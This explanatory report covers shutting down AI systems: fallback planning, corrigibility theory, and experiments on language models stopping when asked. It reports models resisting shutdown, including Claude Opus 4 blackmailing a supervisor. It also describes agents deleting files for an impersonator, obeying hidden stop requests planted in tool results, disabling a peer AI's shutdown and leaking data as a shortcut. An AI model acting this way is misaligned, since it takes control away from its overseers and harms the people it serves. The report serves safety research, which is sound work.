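When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. Replacing a whole model is harder than rerouting single requests, because the substitute must have enough servers for all the extra traffic and be able to do the work. Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens at once, so a task that uses most of them would fail on a model with a smaller limit.

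An older model can sometimes handle a surge in requests. On 17 June, GLM-5.1 processed 345 billion tokens on OpenRouter, more than five times its usual daily traffic, before its successor took over. *Quantitative Analysis* could not establish whether software redirected the requests automatically or developers switched by hand.

The main objection to a fallback model is that it may have the same fault as the model it replaces. Anthropic tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the report behind the June order and found that Opus 4.8 could identify them too. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstrated attack. Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had therefore revealed no unique danger. But if those abilities did justify withdrawing Fable 5, the recommended substitute had them too.

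The best fallback therefore depends on why the system was stopped. An older model from the same developer should not have a fault that the latest update introduced, but it may share a flaw that comes from shared training data or methods. It may also run on the same infrastructure. The September outage affected Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 together.

A backup supplier helps less if it relies on the same cloud provider as the main supplier. Suppose each service is unavailable 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both are down at the same time for about 53 minutes a year. If 27 per cent of each service's downtime comes from a shared cloud provider, this rises to about 24 hours. Buyers should ask a backup supplier which other companies it depends on.

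### Manual work, gradual withdrawal and rehearsals

People are less likely than another model to share an AI system's fault, but they need to stay in practice. A hospital could have its pharmacists check some prescriptions by hand every week, even when the AI is working well. This takes time and gives up some of the savings that made the AI attractive, so managers will be tempted to drop it after a few months without a failure.

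A provider could also withdraw a model gradually. It might refuse new customers first, then disable the riskiest functions, and give hospitals a few extra days to switch. That would spread the work of finding substitutes over time and reveal forgotten dependencies while the provider could still help. But the dangerous system would keep running in the meantime, and anyone misusing it would get a warning. Gradual withdrawal suits a fault that does harm slowly, such as biased advice, much better than an attack in progress.

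Companies can prepare for either kind of stop by rehearsing it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that companies should first list where they use AI models, which providers they rely on, and what data and systems those models connect to. They could then switch off one model during a quiet period and see what fails. A rehearsal might uncover a problem like the one with the Cloudflare login page before an emergency.

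The restart needs rehearsing too. In October 2025, Amazon Web Services took about three hours to fix a fault in the internet address records of one of its databases. Some of its other services did not recover until about 14 hours after the fault began, partly because the system that manages its servers could not keep up with the backlog of reconnections.

A short rehearsal has the same weakness as a short outage, because people can put off difficult work until it ends. The hospital could pass a one-hour test with three pharmacists and a small backlog, but still not be able to find the two extra pharmacists it would need for a three-week withdrawal.

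## Formal theory: when an agent has reason to prevent or seek a stop

A factory press runs the same way whether or not its emergency stop works. This assumption never needed justification in machinery standards, because a press doesn't adjust its strokes based on predictions about who might stop it.

An agent that chooses actions by their expected results can forecast how being switched off would affect its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts the problem as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose an agent's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, and there is a one in ten chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If it disables the switch first, it always succeeds. A program that picks the action with the best chance of success will therefore disable the switch, even though nobody programmed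 it to preserve itself.

The same reasoning applies to almost any fixed goal. It also gives an agent a reason to press its own stop button if the agent expects a better result from being off.

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown and does not act to prevent them. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to design such an agent by adjusting its goal so that it would lose nothing when someone switched it off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues argued that, at best, this makes the agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. They looked for a way to give the agent a positive reason to keep the switch working.

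### The off-switch game

In the off-switch game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The robot knows only these probabilities, while the human knows the actual value.

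- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot does at least as well by letting an unerring human decide whether to switch it off as it does by acting immediately or switching itself off. Deferring is strictly better when the robot thinks its action could be good or bad, because the human's decision gives it information it lacks. A stop caused by lightning would give it no such information, so the robot would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

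If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, in either direction, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e. This falls below zero when e exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Past that point, because acting would still be worth −2, the robot in this example switches itself off, which is wasteful but not dangerous.

A robot that is more confident in its action behaves differently. In the table, the values stay at +10 and −20, and only the odds change.

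| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an unerring human | Human error rate above which deferring stops paying | What the robot does then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without asking |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
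| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

A robot that is 95 per cent confident in its action will defer to a human who errs 5 per cent of the time, but one that is 99 per cent confident will act without asking. If that confidence is justified, little is lost. But the switch fails when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when people need it most. If the robot is 99 per cent confident but the true probability is 60 per cent, it acts and produces −2 on average, while deferring to the same human would have produced 5.3.

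Bypassing a human is sometimes justified, though. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch. Factories face a milder version of this problem, and regulators have settled it by specifying who may stop which equipment. In the game, the robot itself judges whether the person at the switch is competent.

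Designers can't fix this by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that added doubt reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise describes how a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

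*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, even if people make mistakes, a robot must still have some doubt about a human's preferences in order to defer to them. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) tested this in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, using 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a human's preferences from 30 imperfect choices. A robot that kept only a best estimate of those preferences never deferred.

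They also criticize how developers collect preferences for training language models. People usually have to say which of two answers is better, even when they find them impossible to compare. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next day, and a robot that treats the change as an error has one more reason to bypass that person.

The game has only one round, and the human is the robot's only source of information about what is good. If the robot could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. The result also weakens when each side knows things the other doesn't. If an agent has verified a backup and its operator hasn't, the operator may stop a harmless deletion, so the stop is weaker evidence of danger. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that giving either side more information can make the AI either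 more or less deferential, so an operator can't assume that a better monitoring screen will make an agent more willing to wait.

### Learners that people interrupt repeatedly

An agent that people repeatedly stop while it is learning may learn where the stops happen. Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a number the designer assigns to results.

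In their example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns the robot only 0.5 on average, and it learns to stay indoors, although the designer wanted it outside. The robot never touches the stop button, but it avoids the place where people press it. Similarly, a billing agent that loses reward whenever a reviewer halts it could learn to avoid the transactions that reviewers look at.

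The interruption policy is part of the remedy. It temporarily replaces the agent's own choice of action so that the stop does not look like part of the task. Whether this is enough depends on how the agent learns.

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard reinforcement learning methods that keep a table estimating how much long-run reward will follow each action in each situation. After every step, both update the estimate for the action just taken, using the reward received plus the estimated value of a next action. Q-learning uses the best next action available, even if the agent takes a different one, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes. If an interruption forces a poor action, Sarsa therefore lowers its estimates for the actions that led to it, and Q-learning does not.

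Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an example in which each reward counts half as much as the same reward one step earlier. An agent can earn 1 at every step by moving back and forth between two places, or 0.9 at every step by staying in the first. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second place force the agent to take a worthless action at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, so a Sarsa learner stays in the first place to avoid them. A Q-learner still values moving at 2.

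Sarsa needs only a small change to behave the same way. "Safe Sarsa" replaces the forced action in its calculation with one the agent would have chosen itself.

These guarantees rest on strong assumptions:

- The designer has chosen the right rewards, and only the interruptions distort them.
- There are finitely many situations, and the agent can get from any one to any other. This excludes irreversible accidents, which are a major reason to have a stop button.
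- The agent tries every action in every situation infinitely often, so the guarantee holds only in the long run.
- While the agent is learning, a press of the button must sometimes have no effect, or the agent could never explore what lies beyond the interruption.

The last assumption is the hardest to reconcile with an emergency stop. In one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, pressing the stop button works with probability 1 − 1/ln t at step t, which is 86 per cent after a thousand steps and 93 per cent after a million. A different constant in the formula makes the stop more reliable, but the agent then explores less. A stop that sometimes fails may be acceptable in a simulator, where an operator can press again, but not beside a machine that ISO requires people to be able to stop at any time.

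Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though no real computer could run the agent itself. They left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly instead of filling in a table of values. Developers mostly use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't apply to those models as it stands.

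A safely interruptible agent acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, so it has no reason to avoid the button, but also no reason to prepare for a stop. If the operator switches the agent off at 2 a.m. every day, it would be useful for the agent to finish its current task by then. Orseau and Armstrong say that getting an agent to prepare in this way may require a completely different solution. Until someone finds one, the agent program should bring the work to a checkpoint before a planned stop, without relying on what the agent has learned.

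### Thornley's three theorems

*The Shutdown Problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is about agents that plan ahead. Thornley wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, neither prevents nor causes the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His theorems show that these requirements are in tension.

The first theorem is about agents that care whether the button is pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out its assumptions: the agent's preferences are consistent, it plans by working backwards from later choices, and it cares only about results, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Suppose such an agent values the future at 100 if the button stays unpressed and at 60 if someone presses it.

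| What the agent does | Chance that the button gets pressed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 80 |
| Tries to prevent the pressing | 10% | 96 |
| Presses the button itself | 90% | 64 |

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 100 to the future in which its stop button is not pressed and 60 to the future in which it is. The agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If the values were swapped, it would press the button itself. An agent has no reason to interfere only if it values the two futures equally.

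The second theorem shows that such a lack of preference is rare in a useful agent, because a useful agent has to tell slightly better results from slightly worse ones. If the agent ranks all results on one scale and rates the two futures exactly equal, adding one more finished task to the future in which the button stays unpressed breaks the tie. To preserve the tie, designers would have to balance the two futures perfectly in every situation the agent might meet.

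The third theorem concerns patience. In the example, preventing the press is worth 16 points more than leaving the button alone. If the press would come ten steps later, an agent that discounts the future by 1 per cent a step will give up as many as 14.5 points now to prevent it. An agent that discounts by half each step will give up almost nothing, but it is also useless for long projects. So the more willing an agent is to work for distant results, the more it will sacrifice to control its button.

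Thorstad objects that the agent in the first theorem hasn't been asked to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than not, but drops it when told to. A request changes what an agent believes, because people who urgently ask for a shutdown have probably seen a danger. An agent that cares about human wishes may also prefer complying to tampering, even if the results are otherwise the same.

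The objection has merit, but it depends on the same conditions as the off-switch game, because the agent has to regard people as well informed or care about what they want. Thorstad also focuses mainly on shutdowns meant to prevent a catastrophe. If someone halts a billing agent over a few disputed invoices, the request is much weaker evidence of danger, so the agent has less reason to change its plans.

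Thornley's remedy is an agent that has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It prefers ten steps of good work to ten steps of bad work, but has no preference between a run of ten steps and a run of twenty. This is different from rating the two runs equal. If the agent rated them equal, adding one more finished task to the longer run would make it prefer that run, but it still has no preference. Such an agent has no reason to give up even a little to change when it shuts down.

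Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested the idea in 2026 by training small agents to collect coins on a grid. Some squares held a button that delayed the agent's shutdown. The trained agents chose almost at random between short and long runs, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either case. Random choice is evidence that they had no preference about length. But an agent that chooses evenly still delays its shutdown about half the time when it gives up nothing by doing so, so the result doesn't show obedience.

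The main drawback is lost performance. If a long run would earn 100 coins and a short one earns 1, an agent that always chooses the long run collects 100, and one that chooses at random averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that this loss has no upper limit, because the agent keeps choosing at random no matter how valuable the longer run becomes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. The loss would matter less where people and ordinary software decide how long an agent runs, and more for an agent that has to keep itself running through a long project.

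### Ranking the stop above every task

Benavoli and colleagues keep the agent's preferences over tasks and add a higher rule: compliance with a shutdown instruction always comes first.

A large bonus for compliance doesn't guarantee that an agent will obey a stop. Suppose obeying is worth 100 points and each task the agent could finish by evading the stop is worth 30. With three tasks left, the agent stops, because 90 is less than 100. With four left, it evades the stop, because 120 is more than 100. Any finite bonus fails if enough tasks remain. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 30 equals infinity plus 5, so the agent can no longer rank a good task above a poor one.

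Their solution is a lexicographic ranking, in which the agent first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and compares them by task value only if they tie. No number of finished tasks can then outweigh one act of disobedience. ISO's rule that an emergency stop takes priority over all other functions has the same structure.

Benavoli and colleagues think it is better to build this ranking in than to have the agent learn it from examples of what people prefer. If the examples don't record whether someone had asked for a shutdown, the agent will learn to favour whichever outcome was more common, so it will always lean towards shutting down or always towards staying on. They leave how to build the ranking into a real system to future work.

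Absolute priority becomes a problem when the agent is uncertain. Suppose an hour spent checking the cable from its stop button would cut the chance of missing a stop from one in a million to one in two million. Under a strict ranking, no amount of useful work outweighs that improvement, and another check could always follow, so the agent might never begin its task. Benavoli and colleagues recognize this difficulty for other rules, such as a strict ban on killing, which would forbid driving a car, but they consider a shutdown instruction clear enough to avoid most of it. However, the agent can still be unsure whether a clear instruction will arrive. Engineers accept a small failure rate and move on, which is a trade-off this ranking forbids.

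The model also takes the human's instruction as given, but a real agent could obey every stop instruction and still have a reason to hide the fault that would have prompted one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) partly addresses this by ranking truthful communication and human access to the off switch above ordinary task success. It also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so a perfectly obedient agent can still do harm if nobody tells it to stop.

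*Human Control* (2023) distinguishes an agent's decision to obey a shutdown instruction from its actual shutdown, and counts a system as shut down only if any subagents it has created are also off.

### An agent whose main goal is its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes giving an agent the primary goal of being shut down, with useful work as its second choice. The agent does the work because it can't reach its off button. If it becomes capable enough to reach the button, it shuts itself down, just as a safety valve opens when the pressure gets too high.

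The design puts the agent inside two sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can reach. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak enough that an agent with any worrying ability could escape it, and the off button is just outside it. For instance, the designers could set up a web page that shuts the agent down when it visits. An agent that gained unrestricted internet access could then achieve its main goal, shutdown, at once and would have no reason to use the access for anything else.

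Conitzer sets out four assumptions under which people who follow the plan would never create a dangerous agent:

- For every dangerous level of ability, some lower level is already enough to open the inner sandbox.
- Developers build and test an agent between those two levels before they build a stronger one.
- That agent presses the button immediately.
- The developers then stop building stronger agents.

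Giving an agent the goal of shutting itself down could go wrong in several ways. The agent might first make other changes to ensure it stays off, or might look for a destructive way to end its own existence. Developers might respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and switching the agent back on. A company that has depended on the agent for years could also lose it overnight if the agent finally solved the puzzle that lets it shut down.

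The most serious difficulty is that the agent has a reason to misbehave. If it can't reach the button but can delete a customer database, and it expects its operators to respond by shutting it down, deleting the database serves its main goal. Conitzer's answer would be that such an ability ought to open the inner sandbox, but then the designers must foresee every harmful thing the agent could do. A lockout also depends on a complete list, in its case of energy sources, but only the agent has a reason to look for what the list omits. Conitzer's alternative, promising a shutdown in return for good work, gives the agent a harmless way to reach its goal, provided it trusts the promise.

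Conitzer presents the valve as an addition to other safeguards. It looks most useful for testing new models in isolation, where there is little to damage and an unexpected shutdown is a helpful warning. It would be a poor choice for a hospital's prescription checker.

### What the theorems can say about trained models

Thornley's theorems rule out some combinations of properties for agents that meet certain conditions. If a company claims that its agent works patiently towards distant results, ranks every outcome on one scale and never has a reason to touch its off switch, the theorems imply that one of those claims is false or that the agent breaks another of Thornley's assumptions, and a buyer can ask the company which it is.

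A particular language model may not meet the conditions. Nobody writes a table of values into such a model, and an instruction in its prompt is only one influence on its output. Conitzer gives an example that affects his own proposal. If a model told to make shutdown its first goal has also been trained to complete every objective it receives, it may put off the shutdown until it has finished the others.

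A theorem can also mislead when its assumptions about training are too weak. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) considered an agent in a situation unlike any in its training, and assumed that every goal consistent with good behaviour in training was equally likely. If the agent could shut down or choose any of nine other options that it could keep returning to, it would have at most about a one in ten chance of choosing shutdown, provided it cared enough about the future. Thorstad replies that trained models carry over what they have learned to new situations. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never encountered one.

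He is right that it is implausible to treat all those goals as equally likely. But his reply doesn't guarantee that a model will carry the right lesson over to new situations. A model trained on thousands of tasks and very few shutdown requests might treat a request as an order to obey or as an obstacle to finishing the task. Thorstad supports including more shutdown requests in training. Developers would then have to test the model on requests unlike those in training, because no theorem can predict which lesson it has learned.

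## Controlled experiments: whether current models let themselves be stopped

Researchers have given language models a task and then interrupted it to test how the models respond to a stop. The stop in these experiments is a message to the model or a program it can access, so the experiments test the AI counterpart of a control circuit. The results still matter to an operator who can revoke the agent's credentials, because an agent that resists a stop may do so before anyone cuts its access.

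### Maths problems and a shutdown warning

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports that it included more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. The models had to solve a series of maths problems and run a command to fetch each one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the model down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems.

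According to Thorstad, three of the most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. He doesn't find this surprising, because the researchers had given them a task and no reason to see the shutdown as anything other than an interruption.

The researchers then added an instruction to allow the shutdown. When this instruction was in the user's message, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67 per cent when the instruction made clear that the shutdown mattered more than the unfinished task, and to 2 per cent when it gave the shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

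Other accounts give very different figures for Grok 4. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter instructions raised its resistance from 93 to 97 per cent. The figures most likely differ because of where the instruction was placed. Schlatter and colleagues also tested it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message, and most models resisted more. This is a problem for companies, which would naturally put a permanent rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

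Thorstad thinks the experiment provides little evidence about catastrophic risk because it used a single, harmless task, and he attributes most of the problem to Grok 4. That attribution is fair only for the runs with an added instruction. In the runs without one, o3 and GPT-5 resisted shutdown about as often as Grok 4.

### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Google DeepMind researchers rebuilt the experiment in 2025 to find out why models resisted shutdown. They argue in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, and couldn't tell which took priority. They tested this by changing the instructions given to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

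| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may appear, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before every other instruction, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after the task is finished | 100% |

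Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. The researchers counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to submit the answers early, which is a stricter measure than Schlatter and colleagues used. Gemini's 7 per cent is therefore its rate of immediate compliance, and the other 93 per cent of runs were not necessarily sabotage. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model.

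A model that complies in all 1,000 runs of a test could still have a true failure rate as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Google DeepMind acknowledges that resistance might reappear with more runs or in a modified test.

Schlatter and colleagues had themselves tried clearer instructions and still found some resistance. Live Science reports that they accepted unclear instructions and survival behaviour as possible causes, but said unclear instructions "can't be the whole explanation". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) adds that models resisted more when told that they would never run again. When Google DeepMind tried the Palisade instructions in its version of the test, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Both sides therefore agree that wording matters a great deal, but Google DeepMind concedes that its results leave room for a mild preference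 for self-preservation.

In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one reader objected that clear instructions fix only one symptom. If a model can work out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing a task, the reader argued, it could apply the same reasoning to many other things its operators don't want, and nobody can list them all in a prompt. One of the researchers replied that avoiding a shutdown to finish a particular task is different from having a general tendency to stay on, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency.

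The reason a model evades a stop matters when choosing a remedy, because better instructions can fix a conflict between two instructions. It matters less to someone trying to stop a billing agent that is charging the wrong customers. The charges continue for just as long whether the agent evades the stop to finish its invoices or to keep itself running.

### Seven models from 2026

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on more realistic work. Elliott Thornley, who proved the shutdown theorems, was a co-author. The researchers cut off recordings of agents at work, inserted a request to stop and observed what the model did next. The recordings came from two sets of test tasks, SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) and Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line work), and from SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions with coding agents. Combining seven models,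 150 recordings, six wordings of the request and ten stopping points gave 63,000 tests.

The agents could check who had sent the stop request. The operator signed it with a secret key, and a separate program verified the signature when an agent asked. The agent could then stop, postpone the stop or refuse it. Simply carrying on with the task also counted as non-compliance.

Models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of the SWE-bench tests, 3.6 per cent of the Terminal-Bench tests and 1.4 per cent of the SWE-chat tests. The failure rates of GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 did not exceed 0.3 per cent on any of the three. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench. In the developers' sessions, it failed to comply with 18.2 per cent of the plainest requests, which began "Stop now, please."

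These rates are far below those of 2025, but the two experiments measure different things. Schlatter and colleagues gave the models an opportunity to interfere with a shutdown, while Biyani and colleagues only asked them to stop. An agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score on the newer test.

In the developers' sessions, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. These failures made up about 180 of 21,000 responses. Some of them may be less serious than they look, because in 18.5 per cent of the SWE-chat failures that the researchers categorized, the agent agreed to stop but chose the "postpone" option.

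The reasons the agents gave varied by benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, the most common was that the request looked suspicious (38.6 per cent of failures), though few of these agents used the signature check. Others put the task first or wanted to finish work that was nearly done. On SWE-bench, just over half gave no reason. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its behaviour, so these figures are only limited evidence of the cause.

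One instruction to stop immediately, which included a warning that the agent had used 95 per cent of its token budget, had the opposite of its intended effect. Kimi K3 responded that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". An operator who wants an agent to stop should probably leave out any explanation that resembles a deadline.

### Stop requests from strangers

Biyani and colleagues had earlier tested the same six wordings without a signature check. They also hid a stop request in files and query results that the agent read while working, and the correct response was to ignore it. The table shows the Terminal-Bench results.

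| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, with signature check | Ignored a genuine stop, without check | Obeyed a hidden stop, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
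| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a way to check the sender, most models did badly on one test or the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored its operator but stopped for most of the hidden requests. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the hidden requests but also almost a quarter of the genuine ones. The hidden requests all used the wording that models ignored least often in genuine requests, so other wordings might have fooled them less often. With only 32 attempts per model, even a model that scored zero could have a true rate of about 9 per cent.

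Without a signature check, 77 per cent of the failures across both sets of test tasks were silent, meaning that the agent kept working without refusing or postponing the stop. An operator therefore has to check that the agent has stopped, just as a mechanic checks that a machine has no power.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test that shows how much harm a false request can do. Several agents had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. One of the researchers was the stranger in Perez's account who posed as an agent's owner by changing his display name.

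In the channel where the researcher had already made suspicious requests, the agent noticed that his permanent user number was different from the owner's and wasn't deceived. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation, and it accepted him as the owner based on the name and his tone. It deleted files for him that held its memory and configuration. According to the case summary, it also complied with a system shutdown, though a screenshot caption describes only that it began preparing one.

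The same agent had published another researcher's name without permission, and he demanded, among other things, that it delete its entire memory file. It refused, describing the deletion as an end to its existence as a coherent agent. But it deleted the same file, along with others, for the man it took to be its owner, so its choice seems to have depended more on who appeared to be asking than on what it would lose.

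The agent also agreed to leave the server. It announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it kept answering whenever someone addressed it because it had no way to ignore messages or halt itself. An agent therefore needs a stop mechanism outside the model even when it is willing to stop.

An emergency stop button doesn't have to check who is pressing it, partly because only people inside the factory can reach it, but a chat message can come from anywhere. A company could give everyone on duty a control that only pauses the agent program. It could then require a signature for stop requests sent as messages and for any command that deletes files or changes who is in charge. The control would need to be out of outsiders' reach, since a stranger who can halt a hospital's prescription checker can do harm.

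### From blackmail to ordinary work

An experiment that Anthropic published in 2025 produced some of the most widely reported evidence of resistance to shutdown. Claude Opus 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* notes that the researchers had deliberately removed less harmful options. The experiment shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

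In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked at more ordinary situations. They used a language model to write workplace scenarios in which nobody asks for anything harmful, but a harmful action might look useful. In one, a hospital's AI system is falling behind with patient summaries and could work faster by sending the records to an outside service. Every scenario also offered a safe way to deal with the problem. The researchers ran 21 models on the scenarios, and another model judged whether each agent had done anything harmful.

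The agents took a harmful action in 20.9 per cent of cases on average. The rate was 26.0 per cent in scenarios that tempted agents to take shortcuts, and 15.8 per cent in scenarios where the agent faced a shutdown or new restrictions. The harmful action could be deceiving a colleague or leaking data, for example, so the 15.8 per cent isn't the share of agents that refused to stop. Blackmail occurred in only 0.3 per cent of the scenarios designed to make it possible.

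Chen and colleagues suggest that developers have trained models especially hard on shutdown because it matters for safety. If so, the low rate may not extend to situations unlike the training. Each scenario also contained a temptation, which made it less ordinary than real office work, so the rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would misbehave on a normal day. Even so, a company deploying agents should probably worry more about careless shortcuts than about an agent resisting shutdown to preserve itself.

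### Stopping another AI system

Companies may want to use one model to supervise another and shut it down when necessary. Researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz tested whether models would do so. Fortune (2026) reported that Gemini 3 Flash disabled another AI system's shutdown mechanism in 99.7 per cent of trials when the two had a history of friendly interaction. Gemini 3 Pro showed the most extreme behaviour overall.

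Dawn Song, one of the California researchers, told Fortune that her team's prompts did not stress the importance of the goal, so the usual objection applies less well to their results. That objection draws on the work of a Google DeepMind team, which had found that models almost never schemed to preserve themselves once the researchers removed such language, and that companies' prompts hardly ever contain it.

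A second Fortune article (2026) reported the researchers' possible explanations. The models may be imitating the way people protect one another, which appears throughout their training data, or they may have a more general aversion to harming other agents. The experiment doesn't show which is right.

Models don't always protect one another. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules that he could later edit. He added a "security test day" on which the agent was to make other agents shut down, and it emailed one of them to try to get it to do so. An agent's willingness to stop another system seems to depend heavily on the situation. It is safer for the supervising model only to raise an alarm and for a person or an ordinary program to carry out the stop.

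### How the results compare with the theory

If the coffee example is right, an agent will resist a stop before its task is finished but have no reason to resist one afterwards. Google DeepMind found almost exactly this. Gemini complied every time the shutdown came after the last answer. In Biyani and colleagues' tests with a signature check, models were also least likely to carry on when the message said that someone had cancelled the task, which left them nothing to finish. But that message didn't mention shutting the model down, so it may also have given a self-preserving model less reason to resist.

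On SWE-bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro's failure rate rose from 1.6 per cent early in the recordings to 6.1 per cent near the end, and agents more often claimed to be nearly finished. This is some further evidence that points more towards a tendency to complete tasks than a desire to keep running, which has no obvious reason to grow as the work nears its end. On Terminal-Bench, however, most failures came around the middle.

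The off-switch game predicts that an agent will defer more readily when a stop request is better evidence of what its operator wants, and a request from an unknown sender is weak evidence. Most models complied more often when they could check the request's signature, and Qwen's failure rate on Terminal-Bench fell from 47.5 to 11.7 per cent. But the check came with instructions on how to stop, which may also have helped.

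Other results fit the theory less well. An agent that only wants to finish its own task has no obvious reason to protect another AI system. The theorems also assume that an agent's preferences are stable, but a stronger sentence in the prompt cut Grok 4's resistance from 67 to 2 per cent. The theorems may describe future agents better than current models.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Matteo Migliarini and colleagues test for self-preservation separately from task completion. A model decides whether to replace one AI system with another, once as the system in use and once as its possible replacement. If it invents drawbacks to switching only when it would be the one replaced, the researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation. This is a better test of self-preservation because the decision is the same in both roles. However, a biased recommendation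 is very different from sabotaging a shutdown.

### Models that recognize a test

Models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, and the maths experiment looks a lot like a test. In a third of Gemini's failures without an advance warning, its reasoning mentioned the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. With a warning, failures were rarer, but 89 per cent of them contained such reasoning. Treating the shutdown as a puzzle may make a model resist more often, while suspecting a safety test may make it comply more often, so the experiment could overstate or understate how often models would resist in real work.

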